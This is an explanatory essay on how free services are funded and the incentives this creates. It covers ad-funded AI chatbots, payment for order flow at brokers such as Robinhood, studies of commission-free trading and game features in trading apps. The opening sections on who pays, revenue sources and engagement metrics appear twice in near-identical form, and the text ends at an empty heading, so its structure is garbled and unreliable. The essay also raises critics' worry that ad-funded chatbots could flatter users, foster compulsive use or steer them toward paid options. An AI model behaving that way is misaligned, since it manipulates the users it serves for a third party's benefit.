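# Free consumer AI products and the incentive to maximize engagement

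## Who pays for a free service

Consumer AI chatbots are programs that answer questions, write text and hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, each have a free version. Running them is expensive because every answer takes computing time. The money comes from investors, people who subscribe to a better version and, increasingly, advertisers. OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that by the end of August the company was reporting ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

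Critics worry that this way of paying for chatbots will make them worse. A developer that earns more when people chat more might end up with a model prone to sycophancy, meaning agreement and flattery beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. The model might also encourage compulsive use, which continues against the user's own considered wishes. Advertising might also lead to commercial persuasion, where a chatbot steers someone toward an option because a third party pays for it. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote in 1998 that they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Proserpio and Wilbur quote this line in *Advertising is an emergent property* alongside the $72.5 billion Google took in from advertising in the last quarter of 2024.

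Applied to chatbots, this reasoning is the incentive argument that the way free products are funded leads developers to make models behave against their users' interests. The argument contains several claims, and some are much better supported than others.

### Where the money comes from

A service is free when its user pays no money for the next use, such as another search, song or chatbot question. The user may still give up time, personal data or a better deal on something else. The user is the person who gets the service, and the payer is whoever sends the provider money for it. The user of a free service is usually not the payer, unlike a shop customer, who is both.

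| Source of money | Everyday example | Payer | What one more use brings in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling orders | A stockbroker that charges no commission and passes its customers' orders to a trading firm | The trading firm | A payment for that order |
| Advertising | Commercial radio | Advertisers | More listening time to sell |
| Data | A weather app that sells its users' locations | Data brokers | A little more data, often much like the last lot |
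| Paid upgrades | Online storage with the first few gigabytes free | Users who want more space | Nothing, until the user upgrades |
| Investors' capital | A new messaging app with no income yet | Shareholders hoping for a later sale | Nothing directly, though growth may raise the company's price |

(The stockbroker's arrangement has a name, payment for order flow.)

The last column is the best guide to how a provider will want people to behave. It describes the marginal incentive, which is what the provider gains or loses from one more trade, message or hour of use. Advertising revenue grows with use, but flat subscription revenue doesn't. Once a customer has paid for the month, another message brings in nothing and uses computing time that the provider has to pay for. The marginal incentive is separate from the question of who pays, since a developer that charges its users by the message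 also gains from more messages.

Even with advertising, more use need not mean more profit. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, write the provider's expected gain from an answer that carries an ad roughly like this:

gain = (chance that the user engages with the answer) × (ad revenue if so) − (cost of computing the answer)

Suppose an answer costs half a cent to compute and its ad earns two cents when the user engages. The provider then makes a profit only if users engage with the ad on more than a quarter of such answers. Below that rate, extra use immediately loses money.

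The OECD's *Quality considerations in digital zero-price markets* (2018), a background note for competition officials, sets out three views on whether users also pay for a free service, in attention or data. The first is that no transaction takes place, because no money changes hands. The second is that attention and data are the price, and the note cites a finding that cheaper mobile apps collect more data than paid ones. The third treats privacy and ad load as aspects of quality instead of price. This last view is the most useful here because it replaces a dispute about terminology with something people can measure.

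Raskovich and Yun (2022), in *Zero-Price Platform Services*, find that a good deal of writing about free products misreads the saying "There is no such thing as a free lunch." The saying means that somebody bears the cost, but that need not be the person who gets the product. If a friend buys you lunch, the friend pays. You may both enjoy the company, or you may be putting up with dull company for the sake of the meal, depending on the lunch.

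### Use is evidence of value, up to a point

Engagement is a measure of how much people use a product, such as messages sent, time spent or days active. Retention is the share of users who still use it after a given time. Firms track both because people tend to stop using products they don't find useful, so a chatbot that nobody returns to is probably a bad one.

OpenAI and Anthropic, each defending its own business model, disagree about how far to trust engagement metrics. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success and adds that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign of usefulness. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude carries no ads, lists both time spent and frequency of return among the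 metrics that advertising would tempt a developer to increase.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how usage can mislead even an honest provider about what people want. A host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away. The same conclusion would have been reasonable if the bowl had held salad.

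Their model splits the user of a media platform into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. Once the reflective self wants to stop, the user still consumes *p*/(1 − *p*) more items on average, which is one if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. The reflective self gets nothing from those items and would rather spend the time elsewhere, but the platform records a longer session and may take it as a sign that the user is happier.

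In the same model, the reflective self decides whether to open the platform. If that is right, coming back is better evidence of value than staying a long time, which supports OpenAI's choice of measure. I would not rely on this argument heavily, because people also open apps out of habit, which is the behaviour that worries critics.

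## Who pays for a free service

Consumer AI chatbots are programs that answer questions, write text and hold conversations in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, all have free versions. Running them is expensive because every answer takes computing time. Subscribers to better versions, investors and, increasingly, advertisers pay for it. OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that by the end of August the company was reporting ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

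Critics worry that this way of paying for chatbots will make them worse. A developer that earns more when people chat more might end up with a model prone to sycophancy, meaning agreement and flattery beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. The model might also encourage compulsive use, which continues against the user's considered wishes. Advertisers' money might lead to commercial persuasion, where a chatbot steers someone toward an option because a third party pays for it. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, raised a similar concern in 1998, when they wrote that they expected ad-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". *Advertising is an emergent property*, by Proserpio and Wilbur, quotes this line alongside the $72.5 billion Google took in from advertising in the last quarter of 2024.

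Applied to chatbots, this reasoning becomes the incentive argument that the way free products are funded leads developers to make models behave against their users' interests. The argument contains several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

### Where the money comes from

A service is free when its user pays no money for the next use, such as another search, song or chatbot question. The user may still give up time, personal data or a better deal on something else. The payer is whoever sends the provider money for the service. Unlike in a shop, the payer for a free service is usually not the person who uses it.

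| Source of money | Everyday example | Payer | What one more use brings in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selling orders | A stockbroker that charges no commission and passes its customers' orders to a trading firm | The trading firm | A payment for that order |
| Advertising | Commercial radio | Advertisers | More listening time to sell |
| Data | A weather app that sells its users' locations | Data brokers | A little more data, often much like the last lot |
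| Paid upgrades | Online storage with the first few gigabytes free | Users who want more space | Nothing, until the user upgrades |
| Investors' capital | A new messaging app with no income yet | Shareholders hoping for a later sale | Nothing directly, though growth may raise the company's price |

The stockbroker's arrangement has a name, payment for order flow.

The last column is the most useful for predicting how a provider will want people to behave. It describes the marginal incentive, which is what the provider gains or loses from one more trade, message or hour of use. Advertising revenue grows with use, but once a customer has paid a flat subscription for the month, another message brings in nothing and adds to the provider's computing bill. Knowing who pays isn't enough to determine this incentive, since a developer that charges by the message has a paying user and still has good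 reason to want more messages.

Even with advertising, more use need not mean more profit. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, write the provider's immediate expected gain from an answer that carries an ad like this:

gain = (chance that the user engages with the answer) × (ad revenue if so) − (cost of computing the answer)

Suppose an answer costs half a cent to compute and the ad shown with it earns two cents when the user engages with the ad. The provider then makes money only if users engage with the ads on more than a quarter of answers. Below that rate, extra use loses money immediately.

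The OECD's *Quality considerations in digital zero-price markets* (2018), a background note for competition officials, sets out three positions on whether users also pay, in attention or data. The first is that no real transaction takes place, since no currency changes hands. The second is that attention and data are the price, and the note cites a finding that cheaper mobile apps collect more data than paid ones. The third treats privacy and ad load as aspects of quality, which can be better or worse like any other. This third position is the most useful for judging chatbots, because people can try to measure privacy and ad load without settling whether they count as a price.

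It also avoids a mistake that Raskovich and Yun (2022), in *Zero-Price Platform Services*, find in antitrust writing about free products. The mistake is to infer from "There is no such thing as a free lunch" that the user must bear the cost, when the proverb means only that somebody does. If a friend buys you lunch, the friend has paid, and you may both enjoy the company. The proverb is equally true if you are putting up with dull company for the sake of the meal.

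### Use is evidence of value, up to a point

Engagement is a measure of how much people use a product, such as messages sent, time spent or days active. Retention is the share of users who are still using it after a given period. Firms track both because people tend to stop using products that aren't useful to them, so a chatbot that nobody returns to is probably a bad one.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how far to trust engagement metrics, and each is defending its own business model. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent, and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign that the product is useful. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude carries no ads, lists both time spent and frequency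 of return among the metrics that advertising would tempt a developer to increase.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how use can mislead even an honest provider. A party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away. The same conclusion would have been reasonable if the bowl had held salad.

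Their model splits the user of a media platform into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue, and at some point it has had enough. After that point, the user still consumes an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, which is one if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. The reflective self gets nothing from those items and would rather spend the time elsewhere, but the platform records a longer session and may take that as a sign that the user is happier.

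In the same model, the reflective self decides whether to open the platform at all. If that is right, return visits are better evidence of value than time spent, which supports OpenAI's choice of measure. But people also open apps out of habit, which is the behaviour that worries the critics. A return visit also shows only that the user preferred the service to the alternatives, perhaps very slightly. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for places in a feed that ranks content by engagement. When all users are alike, creators add attention-getting tricks until the content has no net value to users, who would be better off with random recommendations. With two kinds of user, either engagement ranking or random recommendations can leave users better off.

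### Is the user the product?

A popular saying about free services is that if you are not paying, you are the product. Conversable Economist's *If You're Not Paying for It, You're the Product* (2018) traces the modern wording to a comment that Andrew Lewis left on the website MetaFilter in August 2010. The idea goes back at least to *Television Delivers People*, a 1973 short film about the television business by Richard Serra and Carlota Fay Schoolman.

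The saying "if you're not paying, you're the product" accurately describes broadcast television, which should be its strongest example. Advertisers pay for viewers' attention, and they pay more for a bigger audience. But viewers don't necessarily lose from this arrangement, because a broadcaster can win an audience by showing programmes that people like, and bored viewers can change the channel. A reader commenting under Techdirt's *Stop Saying 'If You're Not Paying, You're The Product'* (2012) defended the original remark on this ground, writing that it made "no claim that being the product is a negative thing". That may be right, but it would make the saying useless as a warning.

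The idea that a free service sells its users' attention is harder to apply to a free tier meant only to win subscribers. Claude's free version has no ads, so nobody is buying its users' attention. Anthropic says it earns its money from subscriptions and contracts with businesses, so paying customers cover the cost of free use, much as they do for free samples in a shop.

Yet the provider still has a reason to care how much free users use the service. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, the provider earns nothing when it serves an ad-free answer, but it benefits later because good experiences accumulate, keep the person using the service and eventually reach a threshold at which the person subscribes. So a developer with no advertisers can want free users to come back often. It may also want the free version to be a little frustrating.

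### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the incentive argument runs as follows.

1. Someone other than the user pays.
2. The payment rises with some activity of the user.
3. The firm therefore shapes the product to raise that activity.
4. The added activity or influence harms the user.
5. Trust, cost, competition and law do not cancel the effect.

The conclusion needs all five. It doesn't need free services to be the only offenders: casinos charge their customers for every game.

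A company's accounts can show whether someone other than the user pays for a free service. This is the case where most of the revenue comes from advertisers or trading firms. It is less true where free users mostly become subscribers, since the user and the payer are then the same person at different times. Contract terms show whether revenue rises with use. A price per order, per ad shown or per click suggests that it does, while a flat fee suggests that it doesn't. Chatbots also have computing costs, so the relevant figure for them is how much one more message earns after costs.

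Step 3 is harder to observe from outside, though theory gives a reason to expect it. Choi and Jeon (2022), in *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets*, write a monopoly platform's profit as

profit = *D*(*u* − *p*) × (*p* + *τβ*)

Let *u* be what the service is worth to a user, *p* its price, and *D*(*u* − *p*) the number of people who join. Each user is worth *β* to advertisers, and the platform keeps a share *τ* of that. A platform that sets its own price has a direct reason to improve the service, because it can charge more for a better one. If the price is fixed at zero, profit is *D*(*u*) × *τβ*, so the user's benefit affects profit only through the number of people who join. If few users would leave, a monopoly platform gains by making the service somewhat worse for users and better for advertisers.

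Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, find something similar for what they call addictiveness, a design choice that makes a service less worth joining but, once joined, draws more of the user's time. Platforms that charge a price unconnected with attention choose none of it. (Their users are not always better off, however. Under some conditions the platforms that live on attention have to offer people more to get them to join.)

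Evidence that managers chose a version of a product that raised use over one that served people better would confirm step 3 in practice. That evidence could come from internal documents or from the choice managers made after an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users. A change in a chatbot's behaviour soon after a change in its funding would also count. Kleinberg and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which a platform designed only to make its users happy still gives them too much of what they find hard to resist, because it treats their behaviour as a sign of what they prefer. Comparing developers helps to separate the two explanations. If companies that rely on subscriptions produce equally flattering models, advertising is probably not the main cause.

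For step 4, the best evidence is an experiment that changes a service's funding or design and then measures how people fare. In one large experiment, Facebook withheld ads from a random group of users for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 53,083 users valued the service and found no significant difference between those who saw ads and those who didn't. Most of the authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, during the research, as their 2024 working paper discloses. The result is strong evidence against assuming that ads make a service much less valuable to its users, but weak evidence about the incentive argument, because both groups used the same Facebook, built by a company that depends on advertising revenue.

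Such a comparison would also miss some harm. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, model a market where some users think ads are more informative than they are. Those users buy too much, which raises the product's price for everyone, including people who saw through the ads. Both groups do worse in this model than they would under subscription. But ads can also widen access. In the model by Ji and colleagues, ad revenue can pay for useful service to people who would get none from a subscription-only provider, though some other users lose. A moderate limit on ads can then leave consumers better off than either a ban or no limit. Step 4 therefore needs to state whether harm is measured against a better free chatbot, a paid one, or none at all.

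On step 5, economists disagree even about whether competition helps or hurts users. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, competition moves the provider toward ad-free answers because annoyed users leave. Choi and Jeon find that competition can tilt design back toward users only if it is strong. They expect young platforms to treat people well until their rivals have gone, and they read Facebook's record on privacy that way. Ichihashi and Kim find that competition hurts users when people have no attention to spare, because each platform becomes more addictive to take time from the others. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, competition helps only in part, because users who overrate ads continue to do so. The effect of competition depends heavily on how easily people can leave. Switching between several capable chatbots is easy at present, which favours the more optimistic models, but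 a chatbot that held years of a person's conversations would be harder to give up.

The need for users' trust could also partly restrain firms. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's site, warns of manipulation by ad-funded chatbots but also notes that companies selling premium versions will need people to trust them. Refuting step 5 on these grounds would require showing that users notice a breach of trust and that enough of them leave to cost the firm more than the breach earned. Refuting it on legal grounds would require showing that penalties outweigh the gain.

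Commission-free trading apps offer a useful test of the argument before applying it to chatbots. Trading firms pay the apps' brokers for customers' orders, so more trading can mean more revenue. Every trade is recorded with its time and price, which researchers can compare with the best public quote. They can also show people different versions of an app and count what they buy. Any resulting harm can be measured in money. Conversations with a chatbot have no comparable measure of harm, and an additional message costs the developer much more than an additional order costs a broker.

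## Payment for order flow and the effects of commission-free trading

American stockbrokers used to charge a commission on every trade. Robinhood, a broker that works mainly through a phone app, opened to the public in 2015 without one, and in late 2019 Charles Schwab, Fidelity and its other large rivals dropped theirs too. Trading firms had already been paying brokers for customers' orders since at least the mid-1980s (Boulton, Shohfi and Walz, 2025, *How Does Payment for Order Flow Influence Markets?*). Arguments about free trading often treat this practice and zero commissions as one thing, although they have had different effects.

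### From the app to the wholesaler

Suppose a customer orders 100 shares at the market price. The public exchanges show a best bid, the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and a best ask, the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. The gap between them is the spread. The broker could send the order to an exchange, where the customer would usually pay the ask. Retail brokers generally send it instead to a wholesaler, a trading firm that sells the customer the shares itself and hopes to replace them for slightly less.

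Wholesalers like these retail orders because the people placing them rarely know anything the rest of the market doesn't. A firm that sells shares to a hedge fund may see the price jump a minute later for reasons the fund had already worked out, but this is less likely when it sells 100 shares to someone trading on a phone. The lower risk lets the wholesaler charge slightly less than the public ask, and the customer's saving is called price improvement. The wholesaler can also pay the broker for sending the order, which is called payment for order flow. US rules allow this payment if the broker discloses it and still seeks the most favourable terms reasonably available for the customer, a duty known as best execution.

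Wholesalers fund both price improvement for customers and payments to brokers from the same margin. In a hypothetical order to buy 100 shares, the best bid is $49.98 and the best ask is $50.02. The midpoint is $50, so a customer who paid the full ask would spend $2 more than at the midpoint. Suppose the wholesaler keeps $1 of this for its costs, risk and profit, and gives up the other $1 to win the order. If the customer gets 80 cents of that dollar and the broker gets 20, the customer pays $50.012 a share. If the customer gets 20 cents and the broker gets 80, the customer pays $50.018. The table also includes a broker that takes the payment and charges a $5 commission.

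| Hypothetical order for 100 shares | $5 commission, 80/20 split | No commission, 80/20 split | No commission, 20/80 split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price improvement for the customer | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Broker's income | $5.20 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Left for the wholesaler | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Customer's cost above the midpoint | $6.20 | $1.20 | $1.80 |
| Customer's cost for 2 orders a year | $12.40 | $2.40 | $3.60 |
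| Customer's cost for 200 orders a year | $1,240 | $240 | $360 |

At this order size, both customers do better without the commission, even at the broker that keeps most of the dollar. The one who trades 200 times a year saves $880 there, provided they would have made 200 trades anyway. If free trading led them to go from two trades to 200, their costs have risen from $12.40 to $360, not counting gains or losses on the shares. The result also changes for larger orders, because the less generous split costs the customer 0.6 cents a share, which exceeds a $5 commission on orders above about 830 shares.

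### Where orders go, and how many there are

Payment for order flow creates two conflicts of interest. A broker may send orders to the wholesalers that pay it most, even when others would give customers a better price. It may also want customers to place more orders, especially the kinds that wholesalers pay well for. Solving the first problem would not solve the second, because a broker could get the best available price on each of 200 trades when the customer would have been better off not making them.

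Brokers are paid far more for some kinds of order than for others. Boulton and colleagues put the payment per $1,000 traded at 8 cents for shares, 80 cents for options and $3.50 for cryptocurrency at Robinhood. (An option is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price by a set date, and it can easily expire worthless.) A broker paid at those rates has a reason to want its customers to trade options and cryptocurrency instead of shares.

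Robinhood's accounts show how much this matters. The 2021 figures below come from Boulton and colleagues, and those for July to September 2026 from EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026). In 2021, transaction-based revenue was mostly payment for order flow. It now also includes other income, such as revenue from event contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens, such as a candidate winning an election.

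| Robinhood | 2021 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction-based revenue | $1.4 billion | $867 million |
| As a share of net revenue | 77% | 61% |
| Part from options | 49% | 46% |
| Part from crypto | 30% | 14% |
| Part from shares | 21% | 14% |
| Part from event contracts | none | 20% |

The company depends less on trading than it did, but trading still brings in most of its revenue. Shares now account for only about 8.5% of net revenue, so a dispute confined to how brokers route share orders leaves out most of what the company earns. The mix can also change quickly. Crypto revenue fell 55% in a year, while event-contract revenue grew more than sixfold. Bill Birmingham, head of research at REX Financial, told Reuters that prediction markets give the same active traders a second outlet.

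Some brokers have a more direct conflict of interest over what their customers trade. *The platform behind the curtain* (Gregersen and Ørmen, 2024), a study of the international trading platform eToro, describes derivative products on which the platform gains when its users lose.

Brokers already had a reason to want frequent trading when they charged commissions. In the hypothetical example, the broker with a commission earns $5.20 an order, while the free broker with the larger payment earns 80 cents and needs six and a half orders to match it. The commission broker therefore had a stronger incentive to encourage each additional order. But commission-free trading removed the $5 charge that had given customers a reason to stop and think before each order.

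### Robinhood's bargain with the trading firms

*In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), provides the clearest evidence of a broker putting payment ahead of its customers' prices. The order settled the SEC's case against Robinhood, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In 2016 Robinhood began negotiating directly with trading firms. Some of them explained that a higher payment to the broker would leave less money for price improvement. At least one said that large retail brokers typically got four times as much price improvement for their customers as payment for themselves, an 80/20 split. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse split, explicitly offering to accept less price improvement for its customers in exchange for higher payments to itself. When one firm said in 2017 that it would pay only a lower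 rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

Robinhood built software that sent each order to the firm with the best recent record of price improvement in that share, but only among firms that had agreed to its rates. The software would have been a good remedy if it had covered all firms.

By March 2019 Robinhood had compared itself with other brokers and found that a much smaller share of its customers' orders received any price improvement. For most orders of more than 100 shares, its customers would have done better to pay another broker a commission of about $5. Compared with competitors' customers, they lost over $15 in price improvement on the average order of more than 500 shares, and over $23 on the average order of more than 2,000. The SEC calculated that customers lost $34.1 million on certain orders between October 2016 and June 2019, after subtracting the commissions they had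 avoided.

Customers would have struggled to find this out. Robinhood disclosed the payments in legally required reports, but from 2014 to 2018 it left them off the web page explaining how it made money. Training documents told customer service staff to "avoid" the subject. In October 2018 the company began claiming that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers. It stopped in June 2019, after SEC examiners had raised concerns, and later paid a $65 million penalty. Fortune's *Robinhood agrees to pay $65 million settlement following SEC claims about trading* (2020) reported Robinhood's response that the settlement concerned historical practices.

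This case is unusually good evidence about motive because the trading firms explained the trade-off to Robinhood before it chose. Robinhood accepted worse terms for its users so that it could earn more from the firms that paid it. The case is less useful for judging how much customers lost overall. The $34.1 million covers "certain" orders, and someone who bought five shares almost certainly saved more in commission than they lost on the price. Averaged over the 9 million accounts that Robinhood had approved by June 2019, the loss is less than $4 each, but it fell on people placing larger orders.

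Other brokers also accepted payment for order flow but typically left most of the money for their customers, so the practice made a bad deal possible but not inevitable.

### The same order at five brokers

Five finance professors used their own money to test whether brokers that took more payment for order flow gave their customers worse prices, as they should have if the practice usually made prices worse. The professors placed 85,000 market orders, sending identical ones at the same moment through six accounts at five brokers. Only some of the brokers took payment for order flow.

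*The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (Schwarz, Barber and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average cost of buying and then selling, excluding commission, ranged from 0.07% at the cheapest account to 0.46% at the most expensive, or $7 to $46 on $10,000 of shares. The same wholesalers systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trades, and differences in payment for order flow did not explain the pattern. The experiment lost about $23,000, according to *Study finds 'astonishing' differences in brokers' pricing of stock trades* (Miller, 2022).

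The small size of the payments helps to explain why they mattered so little. At the average rate for shares given by Boulton and colleagues, payment on a purchase and a sale comes to 0.016% of the money traded. Even if customers bore all of it, that would be about one twenty-fourth of the gap between the cheapest and most expensive accounts. The two figures come from different samples, but they are far enough apart that this hardly matters.

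The experiment also produced a much-repeated estimate of what small investors lose, which InvestmentNews reported under the misleading headline *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says* (2022). The $34 billion is an estimate, extrapolated from 128 stocks to the whole country, of what investors would save if the best of the five brokers had handled their orders instead of the fourth best. All five offered commission-free trading, so the figure measures the cost of using a worse broker rather than the cost of free trading.

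Joe Mecane of Citadel Securities, one of the two wholesalers that handled most of the orders, interpreted the study as showing that payment has no impact on the prices investors pay. Citadel has a stake in the question, and the claim is too strong. The 85,000 orders allow a precise estimate of each account's trading costs, but the effect of payment has to be judged from only six accounts. Schwarz suggested that some brokers had negotiated better terms than others. That explanation fits the Robinhood case well, since the split between payment and price improvement is one of the terms brokers negotiate.

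The defence is also weaker outside the stock market. According to Boulton and colleagues, Ernst and Spatt found that wholesalers offered narrower spreads than exchanges on shares, but that payment for order flow in options was associated with less price improvement and worse prices. Options are Robinhood's largest source of trading revenue. Share orders, which the most reassuring findings concern, bring in less than a third as much.

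### What people did when trading became free

The experiment with identical orders held the amount of trading fixed, so it could not show whether cheaper trading changes what people do. In 2019, eToro made it possible to test this by removing a 0.8% fee only in certain countries and only on share trades made without borrowed money.

Even-Tov, So and colleagues (2023) described the results in a letter to the SEC, using records from more than 160,000 users. They compared trading before and after the change, in countries with and without it, and in trades that did and didn't qualify. If a rising market had caused the increase, trading would have risen in the other countries too. A local cause would probably have affected the trades that still carried a fee.

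Users made over 30% more trades a month once the fee was removed. They also held more diversified portfolios. Their returns before fees did not change, but returns after fees improved significantly. New users joined, and they tended to be younger and less experienced, with smaller accounts. This is good evidence for the defenders of free trading. It also shows that removing a fee can change behaviour a great deal without any payment from a wholesaler.

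But critics worry about the most active traders rather than the average user. In a summary of the same research, the investment writer Klement notes that these traders still had negative returns after fees. Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin studied similar people in Taiwan, where the government halved its tax on day trades (buying and selling within a single day) from 0.3% to 0.15% in April 2017. They followed 14,000 accounts with a history of day trading, as Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) reports.

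Their day trading rose by 30%, about the same increase as at eToro, but with the opposite outcome. The tax cut should have raised their average portfolio return by more than 1% if they had kept trading as before, but the return fell by 0.8%. Day trading rose by 45% in the smallest accounts, whose owners were the worst at trading, and by 22% in the largest. The less sophisticated investors' annual losses grew from about 6% of their portfolios to about 9%. They also seem to have traded less carefully, placing more orders at round-number prices and leaving more orders unattended.

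The two studies can be reconciled because they involve savings of different sizes and different groups of traders. When trading gets cheaper, people save money on trades they would have made anyway but bear any losses on the extra trades. If someone goes from ten trades of $1,000 to thirteen, eToro's change would save them $80 on the original ten, so the three new trades would have to lose about $27 each to cancel the benefit. Taiwan's tax cut would save only $15, so a loss of $5 on each new trade would cancel it. The Taiwanese study also selected people who already day-traded, many of whom were losing money at it. Cheaper trading is probably good for most people who trade occasionally and bad for a minority who trade a lot.

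In *Trading Volume Shares and Market Quality*, Jain, Mishra and colleagues (2021) compared U.S. brokers that dropped commissions with those that didn't. The brokers that dropped them gained a larger share of customers' assets. They also shifted trading from exchanges to wholesalers, which can pay brokers for orders, possibly to replace the lost revenue. Price improvement per share fell for stocks popular with small investors.

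Jain and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that effective spreads narrowed, so that last finding doesn't by itself show that customers were paying for free trading indirectly. The effective spread measures how far the price a customer gets is from the midpoint. Both things can happen at once because price improvement is measured against the public quote. If the spread in the hypothetical example shrank from four cents to two and price improvement halved to 0.4 cents a share, the customer would pay 0.6 cents above the midpoint instead of 1.2, a better price despite the smaller improvement. Spreads probably narrowed partly because small investors no longer paid a commission on each order, so they could offer to buy or sell at prices inside the existing spread.

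The result on price improvement comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, so it is less reliable than the finding on routing. Still, it is a reason not to judge brokers by price improvement alone.

### The case of crypto

Crypto is where payment is highest, so harm from it should be easiest to find there. Robinhood introduced trading in 19 crypto assets between January 2018 and October 2022, and Boulton and colleagues used the staggered dates to see what happened to each market. (Walz works at the SEC, which published the working paper without endorsing it.)

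Wholesalers were expected to harm the open market by taking the orders of people with no special knowledge. Traders on the open market would then be more likely to face someone who knows more than they do, and would protect themselves by quoting wider spreads. Everyone who trades there would pay more as a result, including people who have never used Robinhood.

Across the full sample, trading volume fell after Robinhood added an asset, while spreads and volatility rose. The estimated extra cost to crypto traders was about $4.8 million a day. But trading volume rose for Bitcoin and Ethereum, by far the most important of the assets, and there was little sign of damage apart from a greater imbalance between buying and selling.

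The study can't cleanly separate the effect of payment from the effect of Robinhood's arrival, because each introduction brought many new customers and payment for their orders at the same time. Robinhood may also have added some assets when public interest in them was near its peak, so volume might have fallen anyway. A better test would compare assets Robinhood introduced with and without payment, but the company gave researchers no such comparison. The $4.8 million is best read as an estimate of what followed the introductions, and it is unclear how much of it was due to payment.

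### Does free trading depend on the payment?

The best defence of payment for order flow is that it made free trading possible. Boulton and colleagues cite an estimate that the twelve largest US brokerages received $3.8 billion from it in 2021. When the SEC proposed changing how brokers handle small investors' orders, Robinhood, Schwab and UBS all said that commissions might return. Even-Tov and colleagues warned that new fees would discourage the younger and poorer investors whom free trading had attracted.

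Banning payment for order flow probably would not bring commissions back everywhere. Some brokers in the experiment by Schwarz and colleagues charged no commission and received no payment for order flow. Brokers also earn interest on customers' idle cash and lend out their shares for a fee. Boulton and colleagues cite Hu and Murphy, who found that what investors might save when wholesalers fill their orders is small compared with recent commissions. This suggests that cheaper technology and other changes explain much of the fall in commissions. Several countries have already banned or restricted payment for order flow.

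Payment for order flow may have been more important in starting free trading than in sustaining it. It supplied more than 80% of Robinhood's revenue from 2015 to the middle of 2016, when the company was small and had little other income. Competition later pushed its larger rivals, which had other sources of income, to drop their commissions. The payments may therefore be part of the reason those rivals' customers trade for free, even though the rivals could now manage without them.

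## Game features in trading apps

In the first quarter of 2020, Robinhood's customers traded 40 times as many shares as Charles Schwab's for each dollar in the average account, and nine times as many as E-Trade's. All three brokers had dropped commissions by then, so free trading alone can't explain the gap. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites these figures and points out that half of Robinhood's users were first-time investors, who may behave differently. But Robinhood's app was also different. It gave new customers a free share after they scratched a picture of a lottery ticket, and it sometimes showed confetti to celebrate their trades.

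### What counts as a game

Gamification is the use of game features such as points, rewards, rankings or celebrations to encourage an activity. These features reward the activity itself, whether or not it was a good idea. People may also use an app more because it makes it easier to do something they have already decided on, teaches them something that helps them decide, or reminds them of something they asked about or would be glad to hear.

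Confetti is the easiest feature to judge. It adds no information to the order confirmation, and it appears before anyone can know whether the trade was a good one.

Under the classification in the Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), a savings-goal tracker is also a game feature because it shows progress toward a target. It is usually benign, since the user picks the target and benefits from reaching it. Progress displays look worse when the company picks the target. Uber told drivers who were about to log off how close they were to an income goal, which the company had sometimes set.

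It matters whether the user asked for a push alert. Someone who sets an alert for when a share reaches $50 has asked for a reminder. An uninvited alert that a share has just gone up, with a question about whether it is time to buy, is closer to a sales pitch, though neither kind of alert is a game.

A list of the most-traded stocks isn't quite a game either, because it ranks companies instead of customers and gives nobody a prize. The Ontario regulator classes it as a prompt that attracts attention and a signal of what other people are doing. Even if the list is accurate, a stock's recent popularity is a poor reason to buy it.

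The word "gamification" is therefore a poor guide to which features deserve concern. It covers the savings tracker but not the uninvited alert. Regulators often prefer the term "digital engagement practices", which covers all four.

### Three experiments with play money

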